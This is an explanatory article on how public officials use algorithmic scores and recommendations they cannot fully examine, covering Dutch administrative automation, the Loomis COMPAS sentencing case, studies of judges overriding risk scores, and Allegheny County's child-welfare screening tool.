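# Public officials who decide on algorithmic outputs they do not fully understand

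## Between a human decision and an automated one

Public bodies in many countries use computer programs to help decide individual cases, such as who receives a benefit or which defendant a judge regards as dangerous. Often the program gives an official a score, category, flag, recommendation or text (an algorithmic output), and the official signs the decision. Suppose a caseworker in a municipal housing office opens a family's application. The screen shows the family's details and "Band 3", the lowest priority. She can sign, or send the file to a supervisor with a request to change the band. She has forty files to finish that day and nothing in this one looks odd, so she signs. A week later the mother comes to the counter and asks why the family is in Band 3. The caseworker truthfully replies that the system works it out from the form, which is all she knows.

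The word "official" covers anyone who exercises public power over a person's case, including caseworkers, judges and agency heads. At one end of the range, an official works alone, collecting the facts, weighing them and writing the decision. At the other end, a fully automated decision takes effect without any person considering the case. Decision support lies between the two. A system is usually said to have a "human in the loop" when a person must act before its output becomes a decision.

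An official's role shrinks unevenly as more of a decision is automated. Software can take over the record-keeping without affecting her judgement. Her role becomes much smaller once the program also weighs the facts and proposes a result, because she then starts from an answer. It becomes smaller again when software selects which cases reach her. She may still sign the decisions after software has taken over most of the work behind them.

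### Street level, screen level, system level

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reconstructs how the Dutch student-grant office moved through the whole range from human to automated decisions in about thirty years. At first, its officers knew most of their applicants and decided who received a grant and how much. They sometimes telephoned students to find out how they were doing. They also gave a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could afford an education too. The political scientist Michael Lipsky had called this kind of office a street-level bureaucracy, one whose staff deal directly with citizens and have wide freedom in what they grant or impose.

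Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print the officers' decisions. Printing required standard types of decision, which in turn required a standard assessment of a standard set of facts. By the early 1980s this had become a screen-level bureaucracy, in which an officer could do little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. The officers remained formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept. A 1986 statute then fixed the assessment in detail, form processors replaced the officers, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, so the form processors began to disappear too. This left a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff build the software, manage the process, answer questions and handle objections.

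| | Street level | Screen level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's part in the single case | Full | Partial | None |
| Role of the computer | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Legal rules | Open, ample discretion | Detailed, little discretion | Detailed, no discretion in execution |
| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | Systems designers |

The line between the last two columns is less firm than it looks in the table, because staff can be part of a process without deciding anything. Bovens and Zouridis count the 1986 office as screen-level, since people sat at screens and typed. But nobody there considered an application before the computer decided it, so those decisions were already fully automated in the sense given above.

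Dutch traffic fines went through the same change more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each take account of the circumstances, and the prosecutor could lower a fine if a driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Under the system that followed, a camera recorded the number plate and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. A missing sign no longer affected the amount, because the new law did not allow for it.

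### Whether the middle lasts

On this account, the official at the screen looks like a transitional figure. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) concluded in *Automated Discretion* that the freedom to decide individual cases seemed doomed in the longer run, though not everywhere at the same pace. The literature review *Digital discretion* also concludes that street-level bureaucracy is shrinking. In the Netherlands in 2014, computers made 77% of child-benefit decisions and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns received each year.

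Tax officials still receive about 1.1 million of the 11 million returns each year, those that match a set of fraud-risk rules. Child-benefit officials receive cases with a foreign element and cases that carry a fraud tag. Software has therefore shaped the official's work before she opens the file, and the first thing she learns about a person may be that they are under suspicion. In *Bureaucracy*, Raso and Adelmant describe a similar division in Canada, where a tool sorts tourist-visa applications from Chinese and Indian citizens, approves those it rates as low-risk, and leaves the others to an official. They argue that such tools displace people without replacing them. Some of the work moves to applicants, employers and programmers, and the official who remains becomes a "co-decider" with the software.

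The kind of law also matters. A rule that sets the fine by how far a driver exceeds the speed limit is easier to turn into code than a statute that lists interests for an official to weigh. Zouridis and colleagues therefore confined their forecast to large agencies that handle routine decisions in bulk, and made no claim about courts, schools or social work. Some legislators have also deliberately kept officials involved by restricting decisions that rest on automated processing alone. Having an official and a computer share the decision was probably a passing stage for simple tax cases, but it looks like a lasting arrangement for cases that are hard, suspect or legally sensitive.

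In an endnote, Bovens and Zouridis mention a 2000 study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson on expert systems, programs that apply legal rules to the facts of a case. The legal quality of decisions improved when the system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. They suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy may be only the "third-best option", which would place it behind both the street-level and system-level bureaucracies.

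### Discretion and the duty to give reasons

Discretion is the freedom the law gives an official to choose between outcomes in an individual case. It allowed the grant officers to respond to a family's real situation, but it also allowed the rule about sewing. Automation removed both. Bovens and Zouridis warned that a system with no room for exceptions can also be arbitrary, because it is rigid. They recommended hardship clauses so that citizens could bring unusual circumstances to a person's attention.

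They also held that discretion had moved to the people who design the software, since someone must decide what a vague term in a statute means before a computer can apply it. The designers of the student-grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, objects to treating the algorithm itself as having discretion. He sees the danger in how automation changes the relations between the people and institutions around it, and so fetters the discretion that officials are supposed to exercise. The two positions are compatible, because designers' choices can limit an official's discretion even if the algorithm has none.

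Since long before computers, English law has not let an official who has a choice treat a policy as if it left none. Oswald, in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, regards the established English rules on discretionary power as a promising way to regulate predictive tools, because they already deal with people who use state power. Whether an official can act on her discretion also depends partly on whether she can override the algorithm, meaning replace its output with a different result. The software may have no field for entering a different result, even when the law allows her to choose one.

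The duty to give reasons legally requires a public body to state the grounds of a decision so that the person affected can understand and challenge it. If the housing office tells the mother that her family lost priority because it has lived in the municipality for less than five years, she can produce an old tenancy agreement. If it tells her that the system calculated the band, she learns where the decision came from but not its grounds. Daly (2019), in *Big Data in Public Administration*, connects this duty with a wider conflict between administrative law and predictive systems. Administrative law emphasises justification, transparency and intelligibility, and is concerned with causes. Predictive systems rely on correlation. They connect a person with other people whose records look similar, which may be accurate and still give her nothing to dispute. Daly guesses that both will adapt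 before either fails.

### Why an official may be unable to follow an output

An output is opaque to an official who cannot find out or understand how it was produced. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity.

The simplest reason officials do not understand an algorithm's output is secrecy. They do not get to see the method because a company is protecting its product, or because an agency fears that people will adapt their answers if they know the rules. Disclosing the method would solve this problem.

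Lack of technical knowledge is a different obstacle, because publishing the code does not help someone who cannot read it. Daly contrasts this with parliamentary procedure, which is very complicated but can be mastered by an outsider with a handbook and enough effort. He adds that the people who operate the systems will not necessarily be experts in machine learning.

These models are complex even for experts. *Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, gives the example of an employment service that wants to learn from its own records which jobseekers to send on which programme. A procedure, not a person, derives the rules of such a model from past cases. In the self-learning systems that *Soul of a new machine* examines, many kinds of data become variables, and the software keeps adjusting how it relates them until its predictions fit known outcomes. Human operators cannot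 trace how the software reached a particular output, and the article concludes that people are poor at monitoring such systems.

A simple program can be as opaque to the person who uses it as a neural network would be. Suppose that the housing band comes from five yes-or-no questions. Overcrowding counts three points, a medical need three, serious disrepair two, five years' residence two, and a child under five one. Six points or more put a family in Band 2, and anything less puts it in Band 3. Anyone with this list could do the sum in her head, but the caseworker does not have it. Sixteen of the thirty-two possible sets of answers lead to Band 3, and the screen looks the same for all of them. She cannot tell which facts counted, or whether the family missed the higher band by one point or by six.

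Old systems can reach this condition without anyone intending it. The Dutch child-benefit and tax programs did ordinary calculations that no one would have called artificial intelligence, yet Zouridis and colleagues found the programs' decision rules "virtually untraceable". Programmers had added to the software for years, and even IT experts could no longer separate the rules from the administrative process around them. Mistakes were also hard to remove. When an agency withdrew a decision that the system had stored as a code, staff sometimes could not delete the code and could only attach a note that it was wrong.

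### Automation bias, rubber-stamping and supposed rationality

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output when other available information shows it to be wrong. The official considers the case but gives the output more weight than the evidence in front of her. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs routinely, without considering the case. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) cites work that attributes rubber-stamping to a lack of time, context or skills. He adds that officials may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A lighter caseload might end rubber-stamping without reducing automation bias.

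An agency cannot detect either of them from the rate of agreement alone, because attentive officials with a good program would also agree with it nearly always. It is also unclear how common they are. Daly treats automation bias as well established, but The Living Library's *From satisficing to artificing* found little deference in its interviews. Interviews are weak evidence about a habit that people may not notice in themselves, and experiments have tested it more directly.

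An official who cannot check an output may still have some grounds for relying on it. Her agency chose the program, specialists may have tested it, and it can draw on more records than she could read. Computer recommendations also have what Zuiderveen Borgesius calls an "air of rationality or infallibility". Supposed rationality is the soundness an official assumes an output has when she cannot check its grounds. The assumption may be correct. According to *Rationality and politics of algorithms* (van der Voort, Klievink and colleagues, 2019), much recent work on big data also presupposes a rational picture of public decision-making, one that has been heavily criticised. But when the official has to explain her decision, she can offer the affected person only her own confidence in the system, and that person is usually less able than she is to test it.

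### Four questions

The same four questions apply to a judge with a risk score and to a caseworker with a housing band:

- What did the official see? A bare category leaves less to work with than a category beside the facts that produced it.
- What did anyone tell the official about how the program produced the output? This includes manuals and training, and any warning about error.
- What could the official do about it? The legal power to override counts for little without the time to use it, or if the software has no place for a different result.
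- What could the official tell the person affected?

The housing caseworker saw a band and a page of details. Nobody had told her about the points. She could have asked a supervisor to change the band, but she had no grounds for asking. At the counter, she could only say that the system had worked it out.

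## Sentencing with a secret risk score: State v. Loomis

Wisconsin judges must explain the sentences they impose. On 12 August 2013 Judge Scott Horne of La Crosse County sent Eric Loomis to prison, and one of the reasons he gave was a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS. Horne did not know how the program had calculated the score, and neither did the prosecutor or the defence, because the company that made it kept the method secret. Loomis appealed, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to continue considering such scores under certain conditions.

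### The plea and the score

The case began with a drive-by shooting in February 2013. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. Under a plea agreement he admitted two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dismissed the other three but had them "read in", which meant the judge could still consider them at sentencing. The two charges he admitted carried a maximum sentence of seventeen and a half years.

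Judge Horne then ordered a presentence report, in which a corrections agent describes the defendant's background for the court. The agent attached an assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program Northpointe had designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. The program uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview. One part of the assessment lists needs, such as housing or treatment for substance abuse. The other is a bar chart of the risks of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten. Loomis's risk was high on all three.

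The chart came with 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could check these answers but not how the program used them.

Even the inputs to the scores were uncertain. David Thompson, a forensic psychologist who testified for Loomis, said that the scores for general and violent reoffending depended only on age at first offence, current age and criminal history. Northpointe's guide for practitioners also mentioned criminal associates and substance abuse. *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's 2016 investigation, reported that the scores were based on 137 questions. Northpointe told ProPublica's reporters that the formula included education and whether the defendant had a job, but it withheld the calculations. Researchers later tried to infer parts of the formula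 from public data, and *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* concludes that the formula differs from what some people had thought.

It was also unclear what a high bar on the chart meant. According to Northpointe's *FAQ Document*, the general scale predicted any arrest within two years, including one for a misdemeanour. In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), objected that nobody had told the court what share of people in Loomis's risk class went on to reoffend.

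The presentence report warned that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited the three high scores as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his history on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

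At a hearing the following year, the judge said that he and his colleagues regularly received training in using COMPAS to choose between prison and supervision in the community. This training contradicted the warning in the file.

### Three objections and the court's answers

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

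Loomis first argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and could not find out whether the score was accurate. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a confidential report that the defence never saw. The justices thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had received the same assessment as the judge, could correct any wrong answers about his record, and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

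This protects a defendant against errors in the data but not in the formula. If the file had listed someone else's arrests as Loomis's, he could have said so, but he could not have shown whether the correction would lower a score from nine to four or leave it at nine. If the program gave arrests too much weight, he had no way to find out.

The court had mixed evidence on how well COMPAS predicted reoffending. A 2012 New York study found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's inmates, while a second Californian study in 2010 judged the general scale adequate but not the violence scale. Nobody had completed a study of Wisconsin offenders. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, using records from Broward County, Florida, found that black defendants were 45% more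 likely than white defendants to receive a higher score, after adjusting for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The justices said they were in no position to evaluate the science.

Loomis's second objection was that the score described a group, while he was entitled to an individualized sentence. Thompson compared COMPAS to car insurance, where a teenage boy with poor grades pays more because boys like him have more accidents. He also imagined a state in which 95% of defendants who go to trial are found guilty. Nobody there would use that figure to convict the next defendant without a trial.

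The court accepted that the score did not predict what an individual would do. Northpointe had written in its own guide that risk assessment was "not about prediction at the individual level". Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never committed a violent offence. But the justices held that a judge who weighs the score with other facts still reaches an individual sentence, and has more information for doing so. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. A secret formula makes this harder, because a judge who wants to allow for a defendant's new job, for example, needs to know whether the program has already counted it.

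The third objection concerned sex. Wisconsin law forbids a judge to sentence a man more harshly because he is a man. Both sides agreed that COMPAS took sex into account, but they disagreed about how. Loomis believed that the program treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the program scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex.

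These two methods would probably have pushed his score in opposite directions. Counting being male as a risk factor raises a man's score. Comparing him with other men would tend to lower it, since men reoffend more on average and the same record stands out less among them. The court did not establish which account was right. It held that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that Judge Horne relied on sex in choosing the sentence.

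### The conditions

The justices unanimously upheld the sentence but restricted the use of COMPAS in future cases. A judge may consider a score when looking for low-risk offenders to keep out of prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, or setting the terms of that supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

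These rules are difficult to apply together. A judge may consider the score when assessing whether a defendant can live safely in the community, but may not let it decide whether to imprison him. When the choice is between probation and prison, these are often the same question.

Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must now also carry a written warning, which makes five points:

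- The maker has refused, on proprietary grounds, to disclose how the program weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
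- Northpointe developed the program for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. In her view, a judge may consider a score as one factor among others but may not rely on it as the basis for the sentence.

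Justice Shirley Abrahamson also joined the majority, but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. During oral argument the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the program worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief on the program's history and accuracy. The court refused over Abrahamson's dissent and gave no reason, although the majority went on to cite the company's publications. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The brief might not have explained how the program worked, because Northpointe had a financial interest in the result and still regarded the formula as a trade secret, but the justices did not understand the program and still had to decide whether judges could safely use it.

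Abrahamson would have required any judge who considers a score to discuss its relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. She thought this would encourage judges to keep up with the research and would give defendants and higher courts an explanation they could follow. The majority required judges to explain only the other factors behind the sentence.

### Would the sentence have been the same?

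The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied heavily on what Judge Horne said after the sentencing when it upheld Loomis's sentence. In January 2015, when he refused a new sentencing hearing, Horne said that the score had only corroborated his view and that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. The court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight".

Rosenberg argued that the judge's words at sentencing showed otherwise, since he had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. The state court of appeals had also taken those words to mean that he relied on it. Rosenberg pointed to a 2013 Wisconsin case, *Travis*, which held that a judge's later denial does not settle whether he relied on inaccurate information. If he did, having other good grounds does not make the sentence valid. But that rule helps only a defendant who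 can first prove the information inaccurate, which is very difficult when the formula is secret. The court also had a reasonable point, since Loomis's lawyer admitted at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

Even if Judge Horne's account is correct, it leaves open what the score added. Corroboration should make a judge more confident only if it brings new information. Suppose a judge has read the record and puts the chance of reoffending at 60%, or odds of three to two. A test gives a high result twice as often for people who reoffend as for people who do not. If the test is independent of the record, a high result doubles the odds to three to one, a chance of 75%. If it only uses the arrests the judge has already counted, the chance is still 60%, though he may feel more confident in it.

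COMPAS was closer to the second kind of test. The court described the scores as resting largely on criminal history, and Judge Horne listed Loomis's history, his history on supervision and the risk assessment as if they were separate reasons. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model performed as well as COMPAS using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests, all of which a judge would normally find in the file.

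The score could still have been useful. A judge may know that a man has twelve arrests without knowing how strongly they predict another, and a formula tested on thousands of cases may estimate this better than intuition. But in that case the program's contribution is its weighting of the facts, which Northpointe would not disclose. So the court's reasoning is most convincing if the score made no difference, because otherwise part of the sentence rested on a calculation that nobody in the courtroom could examine.

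The written warning helps with some of this. A judge who knows nothing about the formula can still obey an instruction not to use the score to set the length of a sentence. The points about accuracy are harder to act on. If a judge reads that the scores may be too high for minority defendants, she still cannot tell whether to treat an eight as a seven or as a four, or whether the problem affects the defendant in front of her. She might be able to find out without the formula. If Wisconsin had followed its own offenders and found that half of those with an eight were arrested again within two years, she could use that figure.

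Loomis's own case gives little reason to expect warnings to have much effect. Judge Horne had the corrections department's warning in the file and still cited the score when he ruled out probation. The justices took the warning's presence as evidence that he knew the score's limits.

The judge was nonetheless in a stronger position than the caseworker with the housing band. He could disregard the score without anyone's permission, and he could give Loomis other reasons for the sentence, such as the shooting and Loomis's record, which Loomis could dispute in detail. He could tell Loomis nothing about the score itself except that COMPAS had rated him high-risk.

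### How judges use scores in practice

Like Wisconsin, Alabama, Colorado, Idaho, Illinois and several other states use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2023, *Online Appendix*). Economists have studied the effects by comparing large numbers of cases, so they don't have to rely on judges' accounts of what influenced them.

Virginia introduced risk scores in the early 2000s for nonviolent felony offenders and sex offenders. Nonviolent offenders with low scores were recommended for diversion from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. Their scores were almost the same, so the recommendation is the most likely cause of any sudden difference in their sentences. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage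 points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the scheme began to measure its overall effect. Judges gave less prison time to nonviolent offenders with low scores and more to those with high scores, leaving the total unchanged. If the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen, but there was no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

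Judges' other aims are part of the explanation. Almost every such tool gives young people high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The scheme raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants and lengthened their sentences by 12%. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%. A judge can make this allowance deliberately only if she knows that youth has raised the score. With COMPAS, she might know that age counts but would not know how much.

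Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for black defendants. Disparities did widen in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more often lenient with a white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same high score.

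A judge who departs from a risk score at sentencing has not necessarily made a mistake, because sentencing has several purposes. Bail is a cleaner test because it mainly concerns how the defendant will behave before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Their data came from one US city and began in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to deal with the missing outcomes.

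They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. The finding seriously weakens the case for treating the power to override as a sufficient safeguard, but abolishing that power would remove some good decisions. If the better judges succeed by adding what the algorithm has missed, keeping its inputs secret makes their work harder.

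Kosuke Imai and colleagues directly tested whether a risk score changes judges' decisions by providing it in some cases, chosen at random, and withholding it in others. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and used the Public Safety Assessment, a score for people awaiting trial. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. Changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out, as they did in Virginia, but the trial does not support the idea that judges simply do what a score suggests.

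Lee and colleagues ran an experiment in university admissions, randomly varying which of two equally accurate models supplied the score on 19,545 applications. The choice of model made little difference to who got in, but the two models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scale. If the same is true of criminal risk, a defendant's place on a ten-point bar may depend partly on which of several equally accurate models the maker chose.

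A recommendation can influence a judge even when it contains no new information about the defendant. Kentucky bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that their decisions changed although the underlying predictions stayed the same. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Judges followed the recommendations unevenly, and the gap in lenient bail between black and white defendants with identical scores grew.

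Albright suggests that a judge who releases someone on her own initiative may be blamed if that person commits a crime, whereas a judge who followed a recommendation can point to it. Stevenson and Doleac offer a similar explanation for what happened in Virginia, where the scheme for sex offenders authorised longer sentences for those with high scores but not shorter ones for those with low scores, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Low scores may have protected judges from political criticism for being lenient.

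Fear of blame can also make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little.

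## Can officials catch a wrong score? Allegheny County and the experiments

The studies of judges show how much a risk score affects their decisions, but they cannot show whether judges notice a miscalculated score, because the researchers did not know which scores were miscalculated. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault from August 2016 to December 2017 showed some wrong risk scores to the staff who decide whether the county should investigate a family for child abuse or neglect. Researchers could later identify these errors by comparing the scores the staff saw with the correct, recalculated scores.

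### From a phone call to a score

A case begins when someone, such as a teacher or a relative, calls the county's hotline about a child. A call screener writes down the allegation and searches the county's records for the children and adults involved. State rules require the county to investigate some allegations, including sexual abuse and bodily injury. For the rest, the county chooses whether to "screen in" the report, which sends a caseworker to the family, or to screen it out.

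The records contain hundreds of items, including earlier reports, criminal history and mental health treatment. Screeners struggle to use them systematically, so in August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses them into a single number. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the tool, according to Allegheny County's undated web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

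*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of the county's screening tool, which contained two statistical models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened the report in. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and a 20 marked the riskiest 5%. The screener saw only the highest score in the report. If one child scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and her brother scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15.

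Scores up to 9 counted as low risk, 10 to 14 as medium and 15 or more as high. A foster-care score of 18 or above triggered a "mandatory screen-in" label, which made investigation the default. Despite the name, a supervisor could still screen the report out after recording the reasons. A screener could only recommend this, since supervisors make the final decision on every report. Among children in reports that the county could choose whether to investigate, more than a quarter received the label, and supervisors overrode it for 21% of those children.

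Accounts differ on when screeners consider the score. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners who reached a recommendation first and then ran the tool. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe the score as one of several things screeners use to reach a recommendation. The order could matter because a screener who already has a view can compare the score with it.

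The county replaced the first version in late 2018. The second takes some account of the type of allegation, and it uses birth records but no longer uses welfare benefit records. It also has a low-risk label, which makes screening out the default unless a supervisor overrides it. In 2026 the county's website still described the tool as in use. Other agencies have adopted similar tools, including those in Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Allegheny County, 2024).

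The website describes the score as an estimate of the chance that a child will be harmed within two years. An earlier page by Allegheny County (2019) more precisely called it a prediction of foster care placement. Officials and courts decide on placement, so the model predicts their decisions. Placement overlaps with harm, but some children who are harmed stay at home.

### What screeners knew about the inputs

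The county has published documents that list the tool's variables and how they count toward the score, but it deliberately told its own screeners very little about them. The tool's designers and administrators feared that staff who understood the calculation would change what they entered to get the score they wanted.

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Those who remembered any training said it had covered how to run the tool and view the score. Few could recall anyone telling them which facts the tool used or how much each counted, and one screener asked the interviewer how it worked.

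Staff had therefore tried to work out how the tool calculated scores. They bet on what the next score would be. Some ran the tool without a relative and then with the relative included, to see how the score changed. Many of their conclusions were correct. For example, they believed that repeated reports and very young children raised the score, and the documentation confirms both. They also believed that the score rose with the number of people in a report. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators do raise it, but additional children lower it. Some staff still thought the type of allegation had no effect years after the county had added it to the model.

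One supervisor ran the tool several times on what seemed to be the same information and saw the score change from 14 to 7. A screener said that using the tool without knowing what went into it was like having "religious faith". That is close to supposed rationality, except that the screener knew they were relying on faith and did not much like it.

### A year and a half of wrong scores

The fault began when the tool went into use. Database queries sometimes returned a zero when the records contained something else, so the model missed parts of a family's history. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were off by many points. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those the model would have produced from the correct data. It used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those in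 which staff had no choice.

The researchers first checked whether the tool had affected decisions. Staff screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, probably because the county investigates as many as it can. But staff chose different reports after the tool was introduced, and the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71% among reports that met the threshold for the mandatory label when correctly scored.

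The wrong scores affected decisions less than one might expect. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Reports that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

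Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in for investigation 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it only because of an error, so supervisors overrode mistaken labels more often than labels in general. Some of the investigations that followed a mistaken label may have been justified, since a family whose correct score was 17 was still at high risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected for scores that were too high but below the top of the scale. It may be easier to notice a danger that the score has missed than to decide that a family with a high score is safe.

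The investigations provide some evidence that the staff's corrections were good. When staff screened in a report whose displayed score of 11 to 15 should have been higher, caseworkers opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for the other reports in that range. Kawakami and colleagues report that these caseworkers do not see the score, so they were not simply agreeing with it.

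None of this proves that anyone recognised a wrong score. Staff who paid little attention to the tool and relied on the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. Staff overrides limited the damage in individual cases, but the fault lasted about a year and a half. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed the fault if the screen had shown the tool's inputs. But they also think a neat summary of the inputs might have discouraged staff from opening the original records, which would have left more errors uncorrected.

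Like Loomis, staff could check the facts behind a score but not how the formula weighed them. The study is good evidence that experienced staff can make up for wrong data, but weaker evidence that they can correct a bad formula.

### Racial disparities with and without the workers

Human judgement can also make an algorithm's results less fair, as it did with bail in Kentucky. Child welfare workers have a history of treating Black and white families differently. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of automatically investigating every child with a score of 15 or more.

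Their original paper reported that the workers had reduced the gap between Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. In April 2022 the county told the researchers about problems in the data, including errors in the numbers that identified individual children, and sent them new data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The new figures below cover reports where staff had a choice.

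| Share of children screened in | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (imaginary policy) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main result survived, but the table shows that the workers reduced a disparity that would have arisen if the county had let the tool decide, which it never did. The gap barely changed from what it had been under the workers' own decisions before the tool arrived.

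The choice of cutoff exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because in the new data the hypothetical policy would have screened in about 59% of these children, while the workers screened in about 47%. A stricter policy would have been a fairer comparison. But if the county had investigated only children with a foster-care score of 18 or more, it would have screened in 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points, which is still larger than the workers' gap.

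In the first analysis, the tool alone was right more often than the workers (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the second, the workers were slightly more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Better data would not completely solve the problem, because an investigation itself makes a child more likely to enter foster care, which is the outcome used to judge the decision.

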